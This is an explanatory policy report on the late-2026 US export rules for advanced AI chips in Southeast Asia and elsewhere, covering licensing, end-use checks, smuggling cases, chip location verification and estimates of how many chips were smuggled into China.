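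Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if whoever exports, reexports or transfers them reports the transaction. The exclusion does not extend to § 744.24. The table shows what happens when three operators each order 2,000 H100s and the seller knows how many each will rent to Chinese companies. It assumes that no other control applies and that the Chinese customers' use does not qualify for the recommender exemption.

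| Operator | Rents 500 to Chinese companies | Rents 1,000 to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Johor | Licence for Malaysia | Licence for Malaysia and under § 744.24 |
| US cloud company in Johor | No licence, but a report | Licence under § 744.24 |
| Philippine company in Manila | No licence | Licence under § 744.24 |

The commerce secretary can add to the five countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens consequences for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It could impose new licence requirements on advanced chips, downgrade a country's status in the export control system, or put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. It also mentions import restrictions, which could hurt industries unrelated to chips.

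If a chip's designer is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips, which now includes Singapore and Malaysia, the same rule leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption that an advanced logic chip from a contract manufacturer falls under 3A090.a.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the ECCN for model weights, 4E091. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for companies that manufacture them. It also restored the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

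American chipmakers had strongly opposed the Diffusion Rule. The US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected to its worldwide system of licences and country quotas, which applied "regardless of use case or cluster size". The replacement covers fewer countries, has no national quotas and includes a size threshold for remote access. But SIA's objection about cluster size still applies to the five-country requirement, which covers a single server as well as a cluster. A small buyer in Malaysia may be worse off than under the Diffusion Rule, which would have let it import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. BIS's summary of the new requirement mentions no such allowance.

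### What took effect when

Both licence requirements took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the Federal Register published the rule. Some early reports, including Garekar's, said the rule would take effect 90 days later. The 90 days apply to data centres that were already providing a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies. They have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". A separate 30-day grace period covered goods already on their way that met its conditions.

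The public can comment until 19 January 2027. That leaves BIS four weeks to make changes before the deadline for existing services, and operators have to prepare their applications without knowing whether the threshold or the treatment of linked sites will change.

### Whether earlier rentals were legal

Garekar reported that until BIS acted, data centres could legally provide computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Wiley also reads the 2009 and 2014 opinions as allowing this. But Morrison Foerster says the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely.

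BIS describes § 744.24 as a "new control" and an extension of existing ones, which supports the operators because it suggests that the old rules did not go this far. BIS also threatens to restrict future exports to these data centres if they miss the 90-day deadline. If it thought the rentals had always been illegal, it would have less reason to give the operators time to apply.

The headquarters test, however, already applied when a Chinese company was the end user of the chips. BIS could argue that a customer was the real end user if that customer had helped choose the hardware, paid for it in advance and taken over a whole hall. The argument would be weak for a company that rented a few servers by the hour, but more plausible for a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant.

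General Prohibition Ten also covers anyone who knowingly finances or services unlawfully bought chips. Lenders and maintenance companies, as well as operators, may therefore want to know how BIS regards a data centre's old contracts, even if the operator stops serving Chinese customers by February.

### Knowing a customer's parent company

BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Garekar notes that operators in Singapore will have to check that a client is not a shell company for a parent in China or another embargoed country.

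Megaspeed shows how difficult this can be. Investigators with access to corporate records and police interviews have spent about two years examining its ownership without publishing a firm answer, and a cloud company lacks their powers and time. Regional estimates are also vague. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the "China-linked" share of Southeast Asia's data-centre capacity at between 32 and 63 per cent.

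The threshold makes screening customers easier if it applies to each one separately. Renting 760 H100s at $2 per chip-hour costs about $13 million a year, and an operator can reasonably ask a customer of that size for its shareholder register, its source of funds and the names of the people who will log in. If BIS instead counts all Chinese customers together, an operator with hundreds of small accounts has to screen every one.

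Chip sellers are one step further than operators from a data centre's customers. A server maker can ask an operator who its customers are, but many operators order chips before they have found tenants, so the seller can usually get no more than a promise about future customers. BIS therefore requires the operator to apply for a licence when the facts change, but this relies on an operator outside the United States to apply even when it could lose its largest customer by doing so.

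### Countries not on the list

The Philippines and India are not among the five, and chips can generally go to locally owned buyers there without a licence. C4ADS found restricted Nvidia chips reaching China through India before the rule existed. In the Super Micro case, Liaw allegedly asked for more than 1,000 servers to go through a company in Japan, a close ally that BIS is unlikely to add to the list. A broker who can no longer use a front company in Kuala Lumpur could set one up in Manila, much as a broker could have moved from Macau to Kuala Lumpur in January 2023.

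There is no good public evidence yet that trade has moved, and a few weeks would be too short for a shift to show in customs data. Hardware smuggling is likely to move faster than the rental business, because servers are easy to redirect, while large data centres take years to build and need power that may not be available elsewhere.

Moving to an unlisted country also gives Chinese companies less of an advantage than it did in 2023, because the remote-access control and the headquarters test apply there as well. BIS can add a country to the list much faster than before, but in unlisted countries it still depends on what sellers know and report.

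### Who bears the cost

Nvidia and the companies that build servers with its chips will probably lose some sales and wait longer for others. Within days of the rule taking effect, Thailand Business News' *Southeast Asia’s AI Data Centre Boom Faces Nvidia Supply Disruptions* (2026) described disruption to Nvidia server deliveries in the region.

The loss is hard to estimate from Nvidia's accounts. According to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), Singapore made up 22 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025, but only 1 per cent of its chips were for use there. Most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. A licence requirement for Singapore does not automatically apply to a chip that a Singapore office pays for and a factory in Taiwan ships to Australia, so the 22 per cent figure greatly overstates the sales at risk.

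American cloud companies may gain because they can import chips into the five countries without the destination licence, while local competitors have to wait for one. Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore as a result. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) makes the same point about Thailand. The advantage is smaller for business with large Chinese customers, because American cloud companies also need a licence under § 744.24 to serve them.

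The administration defended H200 sales to China by arguing that they would leave Huawei less of an opening. The same argument counts against making a Malaysian operator wait months for Nvidia chips. BIS answers that these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and that a licence lets legitimate sales continue. The rule's cost to American sellers will depend largely on how quickly BIS processes applications.

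### How the five governments responded

Singapore tried to protect both its reputation and its supply of chips. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that the country did not condone companies using their links with it to break other countries' laws. On 17 November, the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help the US check how companies in Singapore use their chips. He said the effect on goods passing through was manageable and that he was more concerned about chips for use in Singapore. The same day, the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access".

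Malaysia has more to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties, and said he would then notify all 117 approved data-centre projects. He later asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips because Malaysia's own records were inadequate, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

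On 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips American companies make there go only to the United States. He refused limits on investors from China or elsewhere who want to make chips in Malaysia for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as agreement to the US rule, but BIS's summary of the rule contains no such condition. The rule restricts advanced chips going into Malaysia, whereas Anwar was talking about chips made in Malaysia, so he may have been describing a separate demand in trade negotiations.

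Five days later Anwar said that the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers and told two ministers to consult chip manufacturers. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reported that he had discussed the matter with Wong and hoped for a common position among Southeast Asian countries. He also hoped to raise it with Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, whose government had said little publicly about the rule.

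Thai officials were calmer. The Commerce Ministry stressed that the rule was not a ban and that only 0.7 per cent of Thailand's chip imports came from the United States, according to bangkokbiznews (2026). That figure is not very reassuring because the rule also covers Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The ministry still sought talks on the licensing criteria and exemptions. The Finance Ministry expected chips to take somewhat longer to arrive but saw no reason to panic, according to Posttoday (2026). Thailand's Board of Investment argued more convincingly that little harm was likely because the country's main digital investors are American and so may qualify for the exclusion.

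Brazil's government began to assess the rule's effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, warned that the rule could affect the federal government's plan to buy a supercomputer and the private data centres that Brazil is encouraging through its Redata programme. Brazil also hopes to sell computing power abroad. In the opinion column *Data center no Brasil*, Souza uses ByteDance's data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará to explain why Washington wants to know who uses the chips there.

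## Checking where chips go after sale

Sellers and licensing officers have to rely largely on what buyers say they will do with the chips. Much of the work of checking those statements after the sale takes place in countries where US officials have no police powers.

### What an inspector does

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check, which the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General calls pre-license checks and post-shipment verifications. Before BIS decides on an application, an officer can visit the buyer to see whether the company exists, does the business it claims to do and could plausibly use the goods. After a shipment, an officer asks to see the goods, checks their serial numbers against the export papers and asks how the company uses the goods.

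The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence, so inspectors nearly always arrive after the goods have left the seller. Export control officers posted to US embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of the checks. Other embassy staff and agents travelling from the United States generally make the rest.

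An inspector doesn't have to examine every server. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 servers on an invoice are missing or fake, and the inspector asks to see 30 serial numbers chosen at random. The chance of hitting at least one of the bad ones is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

This works only if the inspector chooses the numbers and can recognise a fake, as the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case suggest. It also confirms only that the servers were there on the day of the inspection, and the owner can move them the next day.

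### Consent from the host country

An export control officer abroad asks the company for a visit, and the host government has to allow or at least tolerate it. This fits Singapore's description of the Megaspeed check as voluntary.

China's consent process is more formal. Under a 2004 understanding between the US and China, BIS asks China's Ministry of Commerce for each visit, and the ministry arranges it with the company. The ministry can therefore delay or prevent a check, and BIS cannot make surprise visits.

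Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts to put the company on its Unverified List, which names foreign buyers whose honesty BIS could not confirm. Sellers cannot use licence exceptions for a company on that list, and they need a signed statement from it even for goods that require no licence. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts to move the company to the Entity List. The policy had some effect. In December 2022 BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after China's commerce ministry let it complete checks.

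BIS has posted an officer to the US consulate in Hong Kong, which also covers Macau. Hong Kong's government says it applies United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries, so it has no policy of helping BIS find servers. It is less clear how much Macau's government would help an officer. The 60-day policy applies in both places as it does on the mainland.

These limits matter most for chips that BIS has licensed. By May 2026 it had approved more than 879,000 chips for buyers in China. If the buyers take delivery, BIS will need Beijing's cooperation to check that the chips are not in a military laboratory. The understanding helps little with smuggled chips, because BIS cannot request a visit to a site it doesn't know about.

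### How many officers BIS has

Few export control officers work abroad, and official figures differ. A proposed amendment before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) puts the number at 11 in 2025, with some officers covering several countries. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives 12. On either figure, officers averaged about 140 checks each that year. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas, though he may have included staff who were not export control officers.

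| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | | 299 | 669 |
| Officials abroad | 11 or 12 officers | 25 | 65 |

The 2026 and 2027 figures come from Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*, and the 2025 budget comes from Peters (2026), *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, the testimony of BIS's enforcement chief. BIS asked for $450 million for the whole bureau in fiscal 2027, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. The request would pay for 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

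Both men told Congress that the unit's resources were spread thin, and Kessler said it should be "orders of magnitude larger". According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, BIS has no long-term plan for the staff it needs, so it is hard to say whether 669 positions would be enough. GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585.

The 1,840 checks covered every kind of dual-use goods. Nvidia alone sells millions of data-centre chips a year. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers, and one officer would need about 14 working weeks to check one serial number per server at two minutes each.

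Most AI chips sit in a fairly small number of large buildings, so checking them is more feasible than a comparison of the number of checks with the number of chips suggests. Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects, fewer than the number of checks an average officer does in a year. BIS could probably visit every large site in Southeast Asia and check a sample of the servers. It would have much more trouble with front companies that rent a warehouse for a month and then disappear.

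BIS can also use penalties to try to deter companies from breaking the rules. It says that civil and criminal penalties in its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment. Such penalties deter established companies with assets in the United States much more than they deter shell companies in places like Kuala Lumpur.

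Peters asked Congress to raise the maximum civil fine, which is now about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is more. Twice the value is usually more for AI servers. The maximum for a sale of just one server at the price in the Atlanta case would be about $454,000.

### What BIS asks sellers to notice

With so few inspectors, BIS relies on sellers to stop bad orders. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. In the guidance, BIS asks sellers to find out when a new customer was founded, who owns it and who will use the chips. It also asks them to tell the customer that US rules apply to the goods, obtain an end-use certificate and consider whether the data centre could run what it has ordered.

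Its warning signs include a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, an address that turns out to be a home, a refusal to say who will use the chips or where the parent company is headquartered, and a data centre operator that cannot show it has the power and cooling for the order. According to a companion statement, a supplier may need a licence to provide chips, or access to them, if it knows that a Chinese company will use them to train AI models for weapons or military intelligence.

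The guidance created no new licence requirement, but a seller who ignores a published warning sign will find it harder to claim ignorance. Some of the signs fit Hao Global, the dormant Texas company that bought from Lenovo. But its owner claimed that the user was in the United States, so a seller who checked only export orders for these signs would have missed them.

Asking about power might have exposed the false leases alleged in the Super Micro case. It would not expose a buyer who owns a real data centre and orders twice as many chips as it can hold, unless the seller knows what other suppliers have delivered.

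### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore treats such deception as a crime against the seller. In February 2025 it charged three men, Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Alan Wei Zhaolun of Singapore and Li Ming of China, with fraud over the purchase of servers. Prosecutors allege that they lied to suppliers about who would use the machines. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went from Dell and Super Micro to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia, according to Chua (2026) in *Nvidia chips case*. The police later named Asus as another supplier.

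In April 2026, prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, with conspiring with Woon and Wei. In July they brought further charges, including fraud and money laundering, and also charged four companies. None of the four people had entered a plea at that point, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). *The Straits Times*, which carried Chua's report, put the assets seized at S$56 million.

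AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported that on 13 November a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, faced 41 charges over 917 servers. Prosecutors accuse him of consenting to offences by two companies in which he was a key officer, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). All of these remain allegations. If each server held eight H100s, together they would contain about 7,300 chips, more than twice the number needed to qualify as a supercomputer under the EAR.

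The charge makes the prosecutors' job easier because they have to show that someone dishonestly misled a supplier, which they can do with order forms, emails and the movements of the goods. They don't have to prove that the servers reached China or that anyone broke a US rule.

Prosecutors cannot charge a buyer with fraud based on false statements if the buyer never made any, perhaps because the seller never asked, even when the next shipment would need a US licence.

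### Why Singapore has no duty to enforce US rules

A government enforces its own laws on its own territory. Treaties can give it duties to other states, and UN Security Council sanctions bind every member state. The EAR is neither. The United States claims authority over a chip in a Singapore warehouse because of the technology that went into it, but that claim doesn't oblige a Singapore customs officer to act.

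Singapore has its own interest in punishing lies told there, because its trade depends on suppliers trusting what local companies tell them. Its police have the same power whether the lie is about a shipment of chips or of medical scanners.

BIS says that several countries have promised, in trade agreements with the United States, to align their export controls with American ones and coordinate on enforcement. BIS has also threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, which gives transit hubs a strong reason to help but no legal duty to do so.

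### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore by regulating the chips themselves. In July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance US-origin AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act, Malaysia's export control law. The government acted under American pressure to stop chips from being rerouted to China, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

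A Malaysian officer who stops a crate for lacking this permit is enforcing Malaysian law, so nobody has to show that the buyer lied to Dell. The phrase "US origin" may cause disputes, however, because most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan.

The clearest public result so far came in October 2026, when Malaysia intercepted servers worth $12.2 million, or about 54 servers at the Atlanta price. They had arrived from one Asian country and were due to leave for another, and the shipping papers described them as electric components. The interception shows that Malaysian officers can find a mislabelled shipment, but not how many others got through.

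The following month, Malaysia said it was working with Singapore and the United States to curb chip smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A deputy minister then told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal reexports with help from customs and other agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

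But the permit rule covers only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. A company that imports servers and declares that they will stay does not need a permit, so officials have no list they can use to check whether servers are missing. This may help explain why Malaysia had to ask Washington for the names of chip importers.

Senator Tom Cotton (2025) credited Malaysia with cracking down and proposed that the United States help the country screen the owners of new data centres. He also suggested faster customs clearance for chips with built-in protection against diversion, which would give honest importers a reason to accept the technology before any law required it.

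Malaysia also has a financial reason to act. Banking executives told Teoh that lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centres while the country waited for possible US controls.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip can provide some evidence of its location. For example, a trusted server in Singapore could send a random number to a chip that should be in Johor. The chip would sign the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and send it back, and the server would measure how long the exchange took. The signature identifies the chip, and using a fresh random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance.

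No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Since the signal has to go out and come back:

maximum distance = 150 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a query within 3 milliseconds is at most 450 kilometres from the sender. It is probably closer, because light in optical fibre travels only about 200 kilometres per millisecond and the chip needs time to sign its answer. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so even a chip that takes 10 milliseconds to answer a query from Singapore cannot be in mainland China.

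A slow reply gives little information about where a chip is. Congestion or an indirect route can stretch the exchange to 40 milliseconds for a chip that has never left Johor, and a delay that long means the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres from the server, a range that includes most of China. Adding servers in other cities helps, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one, but a data centre's poor connections may still make it impossible to confirm that the chip is where it should be.

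The method is also too coarse to show which side of some borders a chip is on. Macau and Zhuhai are next to each other, and moving a server five kilometres changes the round-trip time in fibre by about 0.05 milliseconds. Delays from ordinary network equipment can easily vary by more than that. Similarly, a fast response to a server in Hong Kong could come from a chip in that city or in Shenzhen. This matters less than it did in 2022, since chips now need a licence for all of these places.

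Even a perfect location check would say nothing about who rents the chip or who ultimately owns the operator.

### How a location check can fail

A smuggler cannot make a chip seem closer than it is by relaying messages, because every extra kilometre adds delay. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key, or tampered with the software that protects the key, could have a machine in Johor respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The difficulty depends on the hardware's design, and a well-funded buyer would have plenty of time to try.

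Keeping the chip offline is simpler, and a military laboratory would probably want to do that anyway. BIS would then hear nothing from the chip, which could also mean that it has broken or is still in its box. But if several hundred chips at one address went silent, BIS would still have good reason to send an officer there.

Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, expects the extra leads to create more work than they are worth. He told Export Compliance Daily (*Larger BIS budget would mean more outreach, enforcement*, 2025) that companies would run into many "false positives", each of which BIS would have to investigate. He would rather spend the money on end-use checks and on tracing chips through sales records.

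The concern is reasonable. If a system covered a million chips and one in a thousand gave a false alarm each month, BIS would receive 12,000 false alarms a year, more than six times the number of checks it now makes. Many would come from the same sites, though, and an email to the operator might resolve most of them. Dunlap's preferred alternative also has a weakness, because buyers in several of the smuggling cases allegedly produced false records.

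### Nvidia's tracking software

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also sends staff to customers' sites to check that its products are still there.

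Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. The new requirement should raise that number, and it applies to the type of company that has caused the most concern in Southeast Asia. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), so companies have little financial reason not to use it.

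The reporting system Nvidia announced is aimed at cloud companies, but a broker who buys GPUs through a property firm in Tampa does not claim to be one. The announcement also leaves open what happens when a provider stops reporting. The obvious response would be to refuse it more chips, but that would matter little to a front company that never planned a second order.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make some form of checking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, the act would require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has diverted them. The committee's text also covers reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it could apply to older chips when their owners resell them.

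Despite its name, the mechanism can be something outside the chip, such as an inspection. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as the options. The Commerce Department would choose among them, and its choice would largely decide what the law achieves. Attestations are signed promises, like the two that the seller in the Atlanta case had.

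Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text describes audits as "periodic", so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The argument is sound, but BIS often cannot make surprise visits in a country whose government has to approve them. This favours the use of signals, which can arrive at any hour.

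By 9 December 2026 the act was part of the House's final text of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House could vote on the bill that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

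The same text includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the related MATCH Act, which would push allies to restrict more chip-making equipment. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, said the package would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that support grew after Huang's testimony in early December. A year earlier, Nvidia led a successful effort to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill.

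### Objections from Nvidia and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the tracking mandate in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that he recalled Nvidia's representatives saying in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Fleet Intelligence has since made it hard to argue that software-based checks are infeasible, though it doesn't prove that they would withstand a determined attacker.

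Nvidia's stronger objection concerns security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building backdoors or kill switches into chips, because hackers and hostile governments could find and use them. A location check doesn't need a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. A tool that only reports a chip's identity and position creates less risk, though some remains because the software must run on machines that hold customers' valuable data and models.

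The Chinese government has made a similar complaint. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied the allegation. The Chinese government has an obvious interest in keeping US officials from learning where its companies' chips are, but a Chinese bank or ministry could also have honest doubts about hardware that reports to a foreign supplier. Compulsory tracking would give such buyers another reason to choose Huawei, so Nvidia would lose legal sales in China. It would not affect the chips that smugglers have already delivered.

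## Estimating how many chips reached China

Court cases and trade records reveal some of the smuggled chips, but any estimate of the total must also include undetected ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its 90 per cent confidence range was 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents reaching China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate was 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power.

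H100-equivalents measure a chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so one B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The median estimate is about 466,000 physical chips. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Smugglers have to divert chips from the legal supply chain outside China and then sell them inside the country. Epoch AI therefore made one estimate from reports of diversion and another from the resale market, and combined them.

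### Twelve documented cases

The diversion estimate starts with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000. The other ten cases add about 30,000, and one of them involved a college student with six chips.

Both large figures are unproven. For Super Micro, Epoch AI counts all $2.5 billion of servers, although prosecutors value those sent to China during a few weeks in 2025 at only $510 million. It counts them all partly because the indictment also alleges that most of Company-1's orders went to China. Megaspeed imported 136,000 chips, of which Nvidia found about 86,000, and Epoch AI counts the other 50,000.

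Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all of these too, but two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia reported visiting said they did not have Megaspeed's servers (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Megaspeed denies smuggling.

If only the $510 million of Super Micro servers reached China and none of Megaspeed's did, the documented total would fall to about 59,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI acknowledges that its tally is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but thinks the true total is almost certainly higher.

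### Allowing for undetected smuggling

To estimate a total from the reported cases, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. The inputs range from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for Super Micro's diverted servers, and from zero to 50,000 for Megaspeed's diverted chips. A further discount, with a median of 20 per cent, allows for false or exaggerated reports. The simulation then divides the discounted total by the estimated share of smuggling that has come to light, which has a median of 25 per cent.

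A rough version of the calculation uses the middle of each range, with Super Micro first, then Megaspeed, then the other ten cases:

(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate affects the result most. Excluding Megaspeed from the rough calculation lowers the estimate to about 435,000. Changing the detection rate to 10 per cent raises it to 1.5 million, and a rate of 60 per cent lowers it to about 255,000. Epoch AI is unsure how high the rate could be, giving a range of 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

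The paper drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that investigators detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The comparison with tax is loose because tax authorities can audit taxpayers at random to learn how much evasion they usually miss, and nobody has done the same for exported chips. If investigators notice an 80,000-chip scheme more easily than a 60-chip one, they could also have missed most smugglers and still found most of the chips.

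A later report suggests that many more chips reached China than the known cases account for. According to Grunewald, two people who know Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. US prosecutors have not charged her, and it is unclear how many of these chips were Megaspeed's. If few of them were already counted in the known cases, the number of documented chips would more than double.

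### Counting sellers inside China

Epoch AI estimated resales by multiplying the number of sellers by how many chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors that year, and the New York Times nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when US restrictions on the H20 pushed buyers towards the black market. The Financial Times had reported that one company sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

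Epoch AI assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through vendors, since some buyers arrange their own imports. If 75 vendors sold 1,600 chips each, they would sell 120,000 chips, and adding the chips that buyers import themselves would bring the total to about 146,000. Over both years, the method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Reporters could find so many sellers because selling these chips is legal in China. But traders may exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same server.

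Epoch AI averaged the simulated results of the two estimates, so the combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million chips is narrower than either estimate's own range. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely unrelated. Five of the 12 cases appear in both estimates, and both rely heavily on the same newspapers, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

### Earlier estimates

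*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It models two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, place large orders with server makers and send on part of what they receive. As a separate check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

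ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added a figure for 2025. News of the Super Micro case alone raised its median estimate for that year from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the medians.

| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
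| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Most of the gap between 140,000 and 660,000 comes from the extra year and the different unit. Epoch AI also assumed that smugglers handled fewer old A100s in 2024 and more Blackwell chips in 2025. The estimates' agreement on the number of chips is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI took its vendor figures from CNAS and ChinaTalk also built on the CNAS estimate.

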